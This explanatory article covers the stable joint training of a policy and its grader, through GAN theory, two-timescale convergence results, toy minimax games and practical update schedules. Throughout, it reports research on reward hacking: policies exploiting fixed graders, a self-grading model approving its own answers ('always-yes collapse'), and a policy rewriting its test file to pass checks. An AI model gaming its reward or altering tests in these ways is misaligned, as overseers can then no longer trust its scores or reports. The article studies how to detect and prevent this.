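# Stabilizing the joint training of a policy and its grader: update rates, smoothness penalties, lagged and frozen graders

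## Why does training a policy and its grader together go wrong?

Many machine-learning systems learn from a score. One model, the policy, produces an output such as an image, a sequence of chords or an answer to a question, and a second model, the grader, scores it. A training algorithm then adjusts the policy to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Engineers use this setup when nobody can write down a formula for good work, as is true of much of what people ask language models to do. In co-training, they also keep training the grader on outputs the policy has just produced.

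In *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*, Wu, Brade and colleagues (2025) trained a policy to play chords under a live melody. The policy plays chords to each melody in a batch, and the grader estimates how likely each chord sequence is to have come from a dataset of existing music. A reinforcement learning algorithm uses that estimate and a separate reward for harmony to make the better-scoring choices more probable. At intervals the grader also trains to tell the dataset's sequences from the policy's newest ones, which makes it a discriminator. Each grader update slightly changes the reward that the policy has just adapted to.

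People accept that complication because policies exploit a grader that stays fixed. This is usually called *reward hacking*, which *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) defines as reaching high reward through unintended shortcuts instead of solving the task. In the music system, the shortcut was to repeat a few simple chords, which fit the melody but bore the musician. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained policies for clinical counselling and creative writing against a fixed model of human preferences. The scores from that model kept rising, while results on outside benchmarks eventually fell.

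A standard way to restrain the policy without changing the grader is the KL penalty, which subtracts from the reward a multiple of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the policy and a reference model, usually the policy as it was before training. The divergence is the average, over the policy's own outputs, of the logarithm of the policy's probability divided by the reference's. If the reference splits evenly between two answers and the policy now picks one of them 90% of the time, the divergence is 0.9 ln 1.8 + 0.1 ln 0.2, or about 0.37. The penalty for a given divergence is the same whether the policy has moved towards a trick or towards better work. In coding experiments in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a policy trained without the penalty came to exploit its grader in up to 49.8% of cases. A heavier KL penalty suppressed the exploit, but accuracy then stayed within three points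 of the untrained model's. Wu and colleagues also found the penalty insufficient, so they added the discriminator.

Joint training of a policy and its grader grew out of three lines of research. The oldest is the generative adversarial network (GAN), which Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues introduced for images in *Generative Adversarial Nets* (2014). A generator turns random noise into pictures, and a discriminator estimates the probability that a picture came from the training data. The inventors compared the pair to counterfeiters and police. The second line is adversarial imitation learning, which Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon proposed in 2016. The discriminator compares an agent's behaviour with an expert's, and its output becomes the agent's reward. The third is the learned reward for language models, in which a reward model is typically fitted once to a set of human comparisons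 and then stays fixed. Ye, Dong and colleagues combined the three in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025), where they trained a small model to imitate GPT-5-Chat against a discriminator that kept learning. When the discriminator was frozen, the small model began to exploit it after about 300 steps.

### The smallest example

A policy and its grader can each make correct updates and still make no progress toward a solution. In a simple example, the policy is a single number x and the grader is a single number y. Training adjusts x to reduce the product xy and adjusts y to increase it. The solution is x = y = 0, where neither can improve its result by changing alone.

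The slope of xy is y in the x direction and x in the y direction. If both players step at the same moment with step size 0.1, the rule is

new x = x − 0.1y  
new y = y + 0.1x

The squares of the new values add up to 1.01(x² + y²), because the cross terms cancel. Each step therefore multiplies the distance from the solution by √1.01, or about 1.005. From (1, 0), the pair moves to (1, 0.1), then to (0.99, 0.2), and continues to spiral outward around the origin. A full turn takes about 63 steps and ends 1.37 units from the solution. After 100 steps, the distance is about 1.64.

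Smaller steps only slow the spiral. At step size 0.01, a full turn takes about 628 steps and adds 3% to the distance from the equilibrium. Ian Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) shows that in the limit of infinitely small steps, the pair circles forever at its starting distance. *Improved Techniques for Training GANs* (2016) uses the same orbit to explain why ordinary gradient descent can't be relied on to solve a game. *Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) states the general result that in games of this product form, simultaneous steps diverge at any positive step size, and diverge faster the more strongly the players' numbers are coupled.

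Updating the policy and grader in turn helps somewhat. If the grader computes its step from the policy's new x, the quantity x² + y² − 0.1xy stays exactly constant, so the pair moves around a slightly flattened circle without diverging or converging. The pair can converge again if each player's objective also curves towards a best value of its own, which xy does not. This may not carry over to real networks. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* reported no theoretical argument for or against convergence in GANs, and observed that in practice they often seem to oscillate.

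### Four ways to fail

*Cycling* is a more realistic form of the xy orbit. *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* (2017) gives an example with three evenly spaced points on a circle. The real data fall on the three points equally often, the generator can produce only one point at a time, and the discriminator can give high scores only near one point. Wherever the generator is, the discriminator's best reply is to give high scores near the real point farthest away, which leaves the generator's output with a score below 0.001. The generator's best reply is to move to that point, where it scores 1. The discriminator then switches to another point, and the best replies never settle. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* reproduces an experiment in which a real GAN behaved similarly, producing one cluster of the data at a time and leaving each as the discriminator learned to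 reject it.

*An overpowering grader* leaves the policy with little to learn from. A beginner who gets zero on every essay cannot tell which essay was better. In the original GAN, the generator minimizes log(1 − D), where D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the picture is real. The slope of this expression with respect to the discriminator's raw output, before it is converted to a probability, has size D. When D is 0.001, the generator receives about a thousandth of the signal it would get if D were close to 1.

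Researchers disagree about how much the grader causes this problem. Goodfellow and colleagues suggested maximizing log D instead, whose slope is 1 − D, or 0.999 in the same situation. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* goes further and holds that it is safe for the discriminator to overpower the generator, since only an optimal discriminator correctly measures the gap between data and output. On that view, the remedy is to change the generator's objective and keep the grader strong. But Padala and Gujar (2018), in *Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)*, summarize an analysis by Martin Arjovsky and Léon Bottou in which the changed objective favours a narrow range of outputs and gives wildly variable updates when the discriminator is less than optimal.

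The problem is different for text, because gradients can't pass back through sampled words, so the policy learns only from the scores of the answers it tried. GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm for language models, takes several answers to the same prompt, subtracts the group's mean score from each answer's score, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If eight bad answers all score exactly 0.001, the update is zero, but if their scores range from 0.0010 to 0.0012, the division can make those tiny differences count as much as the gap between a good answer and a bad one. The policy then trains on what may be noise.

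*Forgetting* happens when the grader trains only on the newest outputs. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy with three possible responses to a prompt: a correct answer, a hallucinated answer and an unhelpful refusal. At first the policy hallucinates, and the grader learns to give hallucinations low scores. The policy then switches to refusals, so hallucinations disappear from the grader's training data. Later updates can overwrite what the grader learned about them, and the policy can then score well by hallucinating again. In one of the paper's runs, with 748 grader updates, a grader trained only on fresh outputs did worse than chance on the policy's current answers at six checks. A grader that took half of each batch from the recent past did worse than chance at one check. The comparison is only suggestive,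 because each grader was scoring a different policy.

*Drift towards leniency* starts from a bias graders already have. *OSReward* (2026) tested models that judge whether a computer-using agent has finished its task, and found three wrong acceptances for every wrong rejection. Training can increase this bias, most directly when one model is both policy and grader. In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) had a model write answers and check each one against a list of requirements, with the share it ticked as its reward. The model can get a higher reward by writing better answers or by ticking more freely, and the reward doesn't distinguish between the two. Its accuracy on IFEval, an instruction-following test with rule-based checks, fell from 73.9% to 55.1% by step 400 while the measured reward rose. The researchers call this "always-yes collapse". In shorter runs, they prevented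 it with correctly labelled examples, stored outputs, repeated votes and a penalty on suspicious ticks, and accuracy reached 77.0%.

Sharing one model also allows other shortcuts. *V1* (2026), which trains a model both to write programs and to judge pairs of them, lists two. The model can score every program 0.5, which is never badly wrong but gives no information, or it can write empty programs, which are easy to judge correctly. A grader with separate weights avoids the direct form of these problems because the policy's reward no longer updates the grader. It can still become lenient if it is trained on its own judgments, because a bad answer it once accepted is then used as an example of a good one.

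### Stable and robust

A run is *stable* if scores and behaviour settle. A grader is *robust* if a policy it wasn't trained with cannot get high scores for bad work. The two are easy to confuse because a policy that keeps finding new ways to exploit the grader undermines both, but either can hold without the other.

Joint training can settle even when the grader has a blind spot. Suppose a policy that answers word problems can commit two faults, padding the answer with filler and getting a sum wrong. A clean answer scores 1, and the grader subtracts 0.8 for padding but nothing for a wrong sum. The policy in training already adds correctly, so it only has to learn to stop padding. Soon every answer scores 1, the grader has nothing to correct, and the run settles. But another policy that writes concise answers with wrong sums would also score 1 from the start.

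Training can be unstable even when the grader is robust. If the grader instead subtracts 0.8 for either fault and adds 0.1 for whichever of two sound layouts, prose or table, the policy used less in the previous round, the policy keeps switching between tables and prose and never settles. The grader is still robust because, for any policy, flawed answers score at most 0.3 and clean ones score at least 1.

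Graders can miss arithmetic errors in well-written solutions. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), a judge with seven billion parameters accepted a fluent solution that added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41.

GAN theory gives another reason to keep the properties separate. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that, for a fixed generator, the best discriminator outputs the density of real data at a point divided by the sum of the real and generated densities there. When the generator succeeds completely, the two densities match, so the discriminator outputs ½ on everything either source produces. The training objective doesn't constrain its output on anything else. A GAN that converges perfectly therefore ends with a grader that gives all good outputs the same score and scores unfamiliar outputs arbitrarily.

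Ye and colleagues saw no sign of reward hacking over thousands of steps with a discriminator they updated alongside the policy, and called the method "highly reliable and robust". The experiment is good evidence of stability but little evidence of robustness, because the discriminator faced only the policy it had trained with. A better test of robustness uses a policy that the grader did not train with. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports such a test for reward models that had first trained on adversarial examples. Policies that then learned from these reward models tended to stray less from their starting point than policies that learned from ordinary ones, and a language-model judge preferred their answers.

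### The tools

The usual stabilizing tools control how fast the reward changes during training, how steeply it varies across outputs, or which past experience still counts. Knowledge of which outputs are good has to come from an outside source, such as reference answers, rules or human judgments.

- Unequal learning rates let one player learn so much faster that it nearly settles before the other moves.
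- An update ratio sets how many policy updates go with each grader update; Wu and colleagues began with five to one.
- A gated update lets the grader learn, or makes it wait, according to how well it is currently doing.
- A gradient penalty adds a term to the grader's loss that punishes steep changes of its score with its input.
- Spectral normalization divides each of the grader's weight matrices by its largest singular value, which limits how much a layer can amplify a small change.
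- A target grader is a lagged copy, usually a running average of the grader's weights, that supplies the reward while the original goes on learning.
- A frozen grader stays fixed for a whole round of policy training and learns only between rounds.
- A replay buffer keeps old policy outputs in the grader's training data.
- A grader pool keeps old graders and combines their scores, or samples one of them, to produce the reward.

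## Do unequal learning rates guarantee convergence?

Unequal learning rates guarantee convergence only under conditions that neural graders rarely meet. The main condition is that the grader would converge to a single optimum if the policy were held fixed, and that a small change in the policy would change this optimum only slightly.

The theory dates from the 1990s and was not designed for GANs, but it addresses a weakness in their original convergence proof, which assumes the discriminator reaches its optimum before every generator update. Padala and Gujar point out that nobody can train a discriminator to convergence at every iteration in finite time. Timescale separation requires only that the grader be near its optimum and get nearer as the run goes on.

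### A fast player and a slow one

Write θ for the policy's weights and w for the grader's. At step n both change at once:

new θ = θ + a(n) · (h(θ, w) + noise)  
new w = w + b(n) · (g(θ, w) + noise)

Here h and g are the directions in which the policy and the grader would move without noise, and a(n) and b(n) are their step sizes. Both step sizes shrink, but slowly enough that their sums are infinite, so the policy and the grader can each still move any distance. The sums of their squares are finite, which lets the noise average out. The ratio a(n)/b(n) tends to zero. For example, if a(n) is n^−0.9 and b(n) is n^−0.6, the grader's step size is about 8 times the policy's at step 1,000 and 63 times at step 1,000,000.

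The analysis starts with a fixed policy θ. With small steps, the grader w closely follows the ordinary differential equation dw/dt = g(θ, w), and if that equation is stable, w settles at a point λ(θ) that depends on the policy. When the policy also moves, the ratio of the grader's step size to the policy's keeps growing, so the grader makes more and more progress while the policy moves a given short distance. The gap between w and λ(θ) therefore closes, so λ(θ) can replace w in the policy's update, and the policy follows dθ/dt = h(θ, λ(θ)).

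Borkar (1997), in *Stochastic approximation with two time scales*, turned this argument into a theorem. Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, restate its conditions. Besides the rules for step sizes and noise, h and g must be Lipschitz, meaning that they change by at most a fixed multiple of any change in the weights. For every θ, solutions of the grader's equation must converge to a single resting point λ(θ) from any starting point, and λ must itself be Lipschitz. Solutions of the policy's equation must likewise converge to a single resting point θ*, and the weights must stay bounded. The pair then converges to (θ*, λ(θ*)) with probability one.

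Borkar assumed that the weights stay bounded. *Convergence of Two Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation* (Vidyasagar, 2026) proves that they do, and also allows noise that is biased or that grows during the run. But it assumes a strong form of stability, in which the combined system approaches its resting point exponentially fast wherever it starts.

An early use was actor-critic learning, a form of reinforcement learning in which the actor is the policy and the critic is a learned estimate of the actor's future reward. *The actor-critic algorithm as multi-time-scale stochastic approximation* (1997) described the method in Borkar's terms. Vijay Konda and John Tsitsiklis later proved that a critic with a linear update rule catches up with its moving target, even though the actor's actions determine which data the critic sees. Their *Convergence Rate of Linear Two-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation*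 (2004) derived the distribution of the remaining errors when both updates are linear. In the long run, the slow player's error has the same spread as if the fast player had responded fully at every step.

These results don't carry over directly to co-training, because a critic estimates rewards that the environment determines, while a grader in co-training sets the reward itself. A linear critic also has a single correct solution for a fixed actor, whereas a grader may have many optimal solutions, or none, for a fixed policy.

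### One game that needs more than speed, and one that doesn't

In the xy game of the previous section, the grader has no best answer. With x fixed at 1, the slope in y is always 1, so y rises forever. If x learns at rate a and y at rate b, then in the limit of small steps x changes at the rate −ay and y at the rate bx. The matrix for this system has rows (0, −a) and (b, 0) and eigenvalues ±i√(ab). The real part of an eigenvalue gives the speed of growth or decay, and the imaginary part gives the speed of rotation. The real part is zero for every choice of a and b, so no ratio of learning rates removes the rotation.

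Unequal learning rates stretch the orbit into an ellipse, on which bx² + ay² is constant, but they don't make the pair converge. With a = 0.001 and b = 0.1, a pair that starts at (1, 0) reaches y = 10, and a full turn takes about 628 steps, the same as when both rates are 0.01. With finite, simultaneous updates, each step multiplies bx² + ay² by 1 + ab, so the pair still spirals outward.

The ratio starts to matter once the grader's objective has a peak of its own. Take

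f = −x² + 2xy − y²/4

with x minimizing and y maximizing. For a fixed x, the grader settles at y = 4x, and putting that into f gives 3x². Against a settled grader, then, the policy does best at x = 0. But if y stays at 0, f is −x², and the policy gains by leaving 0 in either direction. Only the grader's response keeps the policy in place, so the response has to come fast enough.

The rates of change are 2ax − 2ay for x and 2bx − by/2 for y. The two eigenvalues sum to 2a − b/2 and multiply to 3ab. Since the product is positive, both real parts are negative exactly when the sum is negative, which means b > 4a. So the origin is stable only if the grader learns more than four times as fast as the policy.

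With a = 0.01, a grader rate of 0.02 makes the distance from the origin grow by about 0.5% a step on average, while a rate of 0.08 makes it shrink by about 0.9%. Finite steps raise the threshold slightly, to 4a/(1 − 6a), a ratio of 4.26 here. The grader's rate b also has an upper limit of about 4.2, above which y overshoots its own optimum. Between ratios of 4 and about 56 the pair spirals inward, and at higher ratios it approaches without rotating. Raising the ratio beyond 56 speeds convergence very little, since x approaches 0 at a rate of about 6a however fast the grader is.

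The threshold of 4 is the policy's curvature, 2, which pushes it outward, divided by the grader's curvature, ½. If we replace −y²/4 with −cy², where c is between 0 and 1, the threshold becomes 1/c. A grader whose objective is nearly flat, with c = 0.01, has to learn a hundred times as fast as the policy.

### The two time-scale rule for GANs

In 2017, Heusel and colleagues applied Borkar's theorem to GANs, with the discriminator learning faster than the generator. They kept his rules for the step sizes and assumed that gradients change smoothly with the weights, which is true of networks with the ELU activation function but not of those with the more common ReLU. They also assumed that the weights stay bounded and that the noise from training on small random batches averages to zero and has bounded variance. For each generator, the discriminator must have a locally stable optimum that shifts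 smoothly as the generator changes, and the generator must have a stable resting point when the discriminator stays at that shifting optimum.

Borkar's result assumes resting points that attract from every starting point, which is unrealistic for neural networks. Heusel and colleagues instead used a later theorem by Karmakar and Bhatnagar that needs only local attraction. That theorem also requires the discriminator, which is the grader here, to eventually stay inside the region from which its optimum attracts it. This assumes away part of the problem, since the grader in an oscillating run may keep leaving that region.

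The paper describes the end point as a "stationary local Nash equilibrium". It defines a local Nash equilibrium as a pair of weights from which neither player can reduce its own loss by making a small change alone. The theorem's conditions don't guarantee such an equilibrium. The game f(x, y) = −x² + 2xy − y²/4 meets all of them, and the pair converges to the origin, but x can improve its result there by moving to 0.1 while y stays at 0, which lowers f from 0 to −0.01. The theorem does establish that both gradients vanish at the end point and that each player's equation is stable there.

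Even a true local Nash equilibrium can be a poor result. "Local" refers to small changes in the weights, so a larger change might still expose a fault. Heusel and colleagues describe a case in their appendix where the generator produces only a few kinds of picture and the discriminator's output is constant across each region of picture space. The discriminator already has the lowest possible error for that generator, and the generator's gradient is zero, so neither can improve. They propose weight decay, a penalty on large weights, to avoid this.

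Their experiments used pairs of constant learning rates, tuned for each dataset. To measure image quality, they introduced the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the means and covariances of an image classifier's internal features on generated and real pictures. Lower scores are better. They tested the convolutional DCGAN and WGAN-GP, which has a gradient penalty.

| Design and dataset | Discriminator rate | Generator rate | Best FID, unequal rates | Best FID, equal rates |
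|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCGAN, CelebA | 0.00001 | 0.0005 | 12.5 | 21.4 |
| DCGAN, CIFAR-10 | 0.0001 | 0.0005 | 36.9 | 37.7 |
| DCGAN, SVHN | 0.00001 | 0.0001 | 12.5 | 21.4 |
| DCGAN, LSUN Bedrooms | 0.00001 | 0.0001 | 57.5 | 70.4 |
| WGAN-GP, CIFAR-10 | 0.0003 | 0.0001 | 24.8 | 29.3 |
| WGAN-GP, LSUN Bedrooms | 0.0003 | 0.0001 | 9.5 | 20.5 |

Over eight runs per setting, results also varied much less between runs with unequal rates, and every equal-rate DCGAN run on CelebA and LSUN Bedrooms eventually diverged. On a text benchmark, unequal rates reduced the divergence between a character-level generator's four-letter sequences and real ones from 0.38 to 0.35. They made no difference for a third design, BEGAN, which holds the two players' losses in a fixed proportion.

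Tuning two rates instead of one clearly helped, but the experiments are weak evidence for the theorem. In all four DCGAN settings the generator had the higher rate, by a factor of 5 to 50, the reverse of what the theorem assumes. Heusel and colleagues reply that a learning rate alone doesn't determine how much the generator disturbs the discriminator, because the loss, the architecture and the size of the gradients also matter. That is reasonable, but it means the theorem's condition on step sizes predicts little about which learning rates will work. A search over pairs of rates also includes the equal pairs, so it should seldom do worse than a search over single rates. The WGAN-GP baseline already favoured the discriminator, which got five updates for each generator update on images and ten on text.

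Their toy problem is less relevant than it looks. In it, x is adjusted to minimize (1 + x²)(100 − y²) and y to maximize it. The run failed with both rates at 0.01, but went straight to the solution at the origin with 0.0001 for x and 0.01 for y. Near the origin, neither player's move affects the other's slope, so there was no rotation for unequal rates to correct. The first run failed because x overshot, since a rate of 0.01 multiplies x by about −1 at every step.

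### What large ratios do guarantee

*What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?* (Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan, 2019) gives a better description of the end point. A Nash equilibrium suits games in which both players choose at the same time, but in a GAN the generator moves first and the discriminator responds. The paper therefore defines a *local minimax point*, where y is a local maximum of f for the given x, and x is a local minimum of the highest value f can reach when y varies nearby. When f is smooth, the pair is a strict local minimax point if f curves downward in y and the value of f after y has responded curves upward in x. The origin of −x² + 2xy − y²/4 meets this condition because f curves downward in y and its value after y has responded is 3x².

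Every local Nash equilibrium is a local minimax point, but some games have only the latter. For example, f(x, y) = sin(x + y) curves the same way in x as in y at every stationary point. A local Nash equilibrium would need f to curve upward in x and downward in y, so the game has none. The grader can still always respond with y = π/2 − x, which gives f its maximum value of 1.

Jin and colleagues then proved that as the ratio of the grader's rate to the policy's tends to infinity, the stable points of gradient training are exactly the strict local minimax points, apart from degenerate cases in which the grader's objective is flat in some direction. They also proved that no single finite ratio works for every game, since c in the formula 1/c above can be arbitrarily small.

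Fiez and Ratliff (2020), in *Gradient Descent-Ascent Provably Converges to Strict Local Minmax Equilibria*, analyzed the remaining learning-rate ratios, those between one and infinity. A stationary point with no flat directions is stable at every ratio above some finite threshold if and only if it is a strict local minimax point. Any point that is stable at equal rates but isn't a local minimax point becomes unstable above some finite ratio.

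They checked both halves in small simulations with two numbers per player. In a game with a threshold of 2, the players circled at a learning-rate ratio of 2 and converged at 2.5, 3, 5 and 10. A second game had one false solution and two genuine ones. The run ended at the false solution at a ratio of 0.75, and at a genuine one at ratios of 5 and 12.

The threshold is hard to use in advance because Fiez and Ratliff compute it from the second derivatives at the equilibrium, which must already be known. The computation also needs the eigenvalues of a matrix that has one row for every pairing of a weight from one player with a weight from the other, or a million rows for two networks of a thousand weights each. The result also guarantees convergence only when the pair starts near the equilibrium, and the researchers leave open how near.

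Their analysis covers the case where a GAN succeeds, with the generator matching the data perfectly and the discriminator's raw output at zero around the data. The objective then has no curvature in the generator's direction, so the 2017 theorem's end point cannot be a strict local Nash equilibrium. In the simplest GAN, with one parameter per player and all the real data at zero, the eigenvalues are purely imaginary, as in the xy game, unless a gradient penalty adds damping.

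*On Gradient Descent Ascent for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Problems* (Lin, Jin and Jordan, 2019) calculates how many gradient evaluations it takes to reach a policy where the slope of the settled value, meaning the objective once the grader has fully adapted, is at most ε. The policy's objective can have any smooth shape, but the grader's must be concave, like a single hill. If the hill is strongly curved everywhere, the number of evaluations grows as κ²/ε², or as κ³/ε⁴ with noisy gradients, where the condition number κ measures how uneven the curvature is. If the hill can be flat in places, the number grows as 1/ε⁶, or as 1/ε⁸ with noisy gradients, so halving ε in the noisy case multiplies the evaluations by 256. The extended version, *Two-Timescale Gradient Descent Ascent Algorithms for Nonconvex Minimax Optimization* (2024), still assumes bounded noise in its analysis of noisy gradients.

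### Guarantees for policies and reward models

Recent work treats reward learning as a *bilevel* problem. The upper level adjusts a reward function, and the lower level trains a policy on it. The upper level's score depends on how the trained policy behaves, for example on whether people prefer its answers. The reward usually updates slowly and the policy quickly, the opposite of the GAN arrangement. *Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Lower-Level Responses* (2026) traces this work to two-timescale methods and notes that most of the guarantees in this work cover only policies trained without constraints.

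*A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (2026) comes closest to Borkar's scheme. Its proof uses five quantities that shrink at different speeds, the fastest as the −9/10 power of the iteration count and the slowest as the −1/20 power. The proof also limits their starting values and some of their ratios. It first bounds the errors of the upper-level variable, the policy and the value estimates separately, then combines these errors into one quantity and bounds it.

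The paper applies the algorithm to language models, but the theorem is of little use there because one of its limits on the starting values has the number of possible states in the denominator. For a language model, each partial text is a state, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10^470 texts of 100 tokens.

By November 2026, the theory covered neural policies. *Improved Sample Complexity Analysis For First Order Bilevel Reinforcement Learning* (2026) guarantees convergence when the reward and the policy are updated together in a single loop, with continuous states and a finite set of actions. It assumes a condition on the covariance of the network's initial features, limits on the network's derivatives, and a fixed KL penalty towards a reference policy. Together, these assumptions provide the curvature that the xy game lacks, and the proof shows that the weights stay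 in the region with this curvature with high probability. The guarantee therefore applies to a policy that the penalty keeps near its reference.

Other guarantees simplify the problem in different ways. *On the Convergence of Self-Improving Online LLM Alignment* (2026) proves convergence for a single-level surrogate, which replaces the nested pair of objectives with one. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Scenarios via Bi-level Optimization* (2026) infers a reward from an expert's behaviour. The average squared slope of its upper-level objective falls as 1/√K over K iterations. To show that the learned policy also approaches the expert's in total reward, the paper also assumes that the reward is linear, meaning a weighted sum of given features. A neural grader satisfies this assumption only if every layer except the last is frozen during training.

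None of these results covers a grader that trains to catch the policy's faults while the policy trains to get past it. They suggest that guaranteeing convergence in that case would require an extra source of curvature, such as a KL penalty, and not just a choice of learning rates.

### Where practice departs from the theorems

Real runs seldom use step sizes that shrink as Borkar's theorem requires, and the ratio between them is usually still finite at the end of a run. With constant steps and noisy gradients, the policy and grader get close to the solution and then keep fluctuating around it. In the game −x² + 2xy − y²/4 with a very fast grader, a policy rate of 0.01 and gradient noise with a standard deviation of 1, x fluctuates around 0 with a standard deviation of about 0.03. Such fluctuations are often harmless, but their size depends on the curvature, which nobody knows for a large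 network.

Adam, the usual optimizer for neural networks, changes the effective ratio of the two learning rates during training. It divides each weight's step by a running average of the size of that weight's recent gradients. If the grader's nominal rate is ten times the policy's, but the policy's gradients have shrunk to a quarter of the size of the grader's, the grader's effective rate in the original equations is only 2.5 times the policy's. That is below the threshold of 4 in the game above. Heusel and colleagues extended their theorem to Adam by assuming that the average squared gradients don't change over time. In co-training they may change a great deal, for example when the grader begins to overpower the policy.

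Policies that write text have noisy gradients because they learn from a few sampled answers per prompt. The theorems allow noise that averages to zero, but common algorithms also introduce bias. GRPO divides by each group's standard deviation, which gives some prompts more weight than others, so its average update isn't the gradient of the average score. A two-timescale argument could still apply to the biased updates, but the pair would then settle at an equilibrium of a different objective. If both players learn on the same timescale and the bias persists, a theorem that Heusel and colleagues recount guarantees only that the pair keeps returning to a region around the solution, not that it stays there. That region can be very large.

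The hardest condition to meet is that the grader has a single best set of weights. In a ReLU network, doubling the weights going into a unit and halving the weights coming out leaves the scores unchanged. The objective is therefore flat along that direction, so the network is one of the degenerate cases that Jin and colleagues and Fiez and Ratliff exclude. Weight decay can break this kind of tie.

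It can't help when the grader's objective has several separate hills. Jin and colleagues give the example

f = 0.2xy − cos y

in which x again minimizes and y maximizes. Let x range from −1 to 1 and y from −2π to 2π. The policy's best choice is x = 0, because at any other x the grader can get more than 1. At x = 0 the grader has two equally good responses, y = π and y = −π. But the slope in x isn't zero at either of them, so gradient training can't stay there.

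If the grader starts near π, the policy moves steadily down to x = −1, and the grader settles nearby at y = 2.94. Making the grader faster doesn't change this. The run converges because the grader is stuck on the wrong hill. The final f of 0.39 looks excellent for the policy, but f would be 1.65 if the grader were on the other hill, at y = −3.34.

### Outputs the policy never produces

A grader can also reach the only maximum of its objective and still score some outputs badly. Its update, the eigenvalues, the threshold ratio and the resting point depend on its scores only for outputs that are in the training data or that the policy currently produces.

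In the word-problem example from the previous section, the policy in training always adds correctly. If the reference answers are also correct, the grader's loss contains no term for wrong sums. Two graders that differ only in whether they score wrong sums 0.1 or 0.9 therefore have the same loss and produce the same training signal for this policy. A run can converge to either grader, and its training curves will look the same.

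In a neural grader, training on correct answers also changes the scores of wrong ones, because all the scores depend on the same weights. Those scores may move in the right direction if the grader has learned something general about arithmetic. Convergence doesn't guarantee this, because no term in the loss rewards scoring wrong answers correctly.

In practice a language model gives almost every answer a tiny probability, but this makes little difference. An answer with a probability of one in a billion has about a 1% chance of appearing in ten million samples. A different policy that initially gets one sum in ten wrong would encounter the score of 0.9 almost immediately.

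## How do practitioners decide how often the grader learns?

Practitioners decide mostly by trial and error. The convergence theorems don't give a usable ratio for neural networks, so practitioners choose settings that have kept their own runs from collapsing, and they seldom test those settings one at a time.

Three settings control how fast the grader learns: the size of each update (the learning rate), how often updates happen (the update ratio), and any condition that must be met before an update (the gate).

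A higher learning rate can partly replace extra updates, and vice versa. In the game −x² + 2xy − y²/4 from the previous section, with the policy held at x, one grader step at rate b multiplies the distance between y and its optimum by 1 − b/2. Five steps at a rate of 0.08 reduce that distance by 18%, and a single step at 0.4 reduces it by 20%. At higher rates the two are no longer equivalent. Five steps at a rate of 1 reduce the distance by 97%, but a single step at a rate of 5 overshoots and leaves y further from the optimum than before. Extra updates are therefore the safer way to speed up a grader, but they take more computing time, and repeated steps on the same few outputs can make the grader memorize them.

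A gate makes the pace depend on how the run is going. While the gate is closed, the policy trains against a fixed reward.

Neither the learning rate nor the update ratio alone is enough to tell whether the policy or the grader learns faster. In the music system of Wu and colleagues, the grader updates at most a fifth as often as the policy, but its peak learning rate is 180 times higher. Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, trained more than 500,000 agents on simulated robot-control tasks and found that the best learning rate for the grader could be 100 to 300 times lower than the agent's. They also found that the best rate depends strongly on how the grader is regularized, and warned that experiments that vary one of these settings while fixing the other can mislead.

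### Too fast and too slow

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) warn in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* that a grader gives the policy uninformative gradients if it learns too fast and misses new exploits if it learns too slowly.

A fast grader can tell all of the policy's outputs from the reference ones without harming training. Ma and colleagues point out that under GRPO, a change in the grader affects the policy only if it changes the order or relative spacing of the scores within a group. Scores of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 can still be useful if the third answer is the best. The grader does harm when it identifies the policy's outputs by a habit they all share, such as a turn of phrase, and its scores stop reflecting which of them is better.

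When the grader learns slowly, the policy keeps earning reward from an exploit after finding it. *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) reports this delay in an arithmetic task where the policy returns both a solution and the test file that checks it, so it can pass by rewriting the test. The grader learns to distinguish the policy's files from example solutions, and its score counts only if the test passes. Cheating rose around step 30 and then fell back to almost zero. The researchers hypothesize that once cheating became common, the grader learned to classify the altered files as the policy's work.

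By the end, the policy cheated in 1% of cases, even though 10% of the example solutions cheated. Policies trained on the test result alone cheated in more than 96% of cases, with or without a KL penalty. The grader's delay did little harm here because the policy had not yet converged on cheating when the reward changed.

### A ratio followed by a gate

In Wu and colleagues' method, Generative Adversarial Post-Training (GAPT), the policy first learns to predict chords from a dataset. It then trains for 1,000 updates with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy. The reward is the sum of the harmony score, penalties for faults such as silence or endless repetition, and −log(1 − D), where D is the estimated probability that an output is real.

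For the first 200 policy updates, the grader updates once every five policy updates. After that, it updates only when the average of −log(1 − D) over the last three policy updates exceeds 1.0, where D is the grader's estimate of the probability that one of the policy's chords is real. If every chord had the same score, D would have to be above 0.63, so the grader would have to rate the chords as more likely real than not. If the policy matched the dataset perfectly and D were ½ everywhere, the average would be 0.69 and the grader would not update.

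The gate made grader updates much less frequent. In the run Wu and colleagues describe, the grader made 40 updates in the first phase and only 27 during the remaining 800 policy updates, or about one for every 30. Each grader update and each policy update consisted of eight gradient steps.

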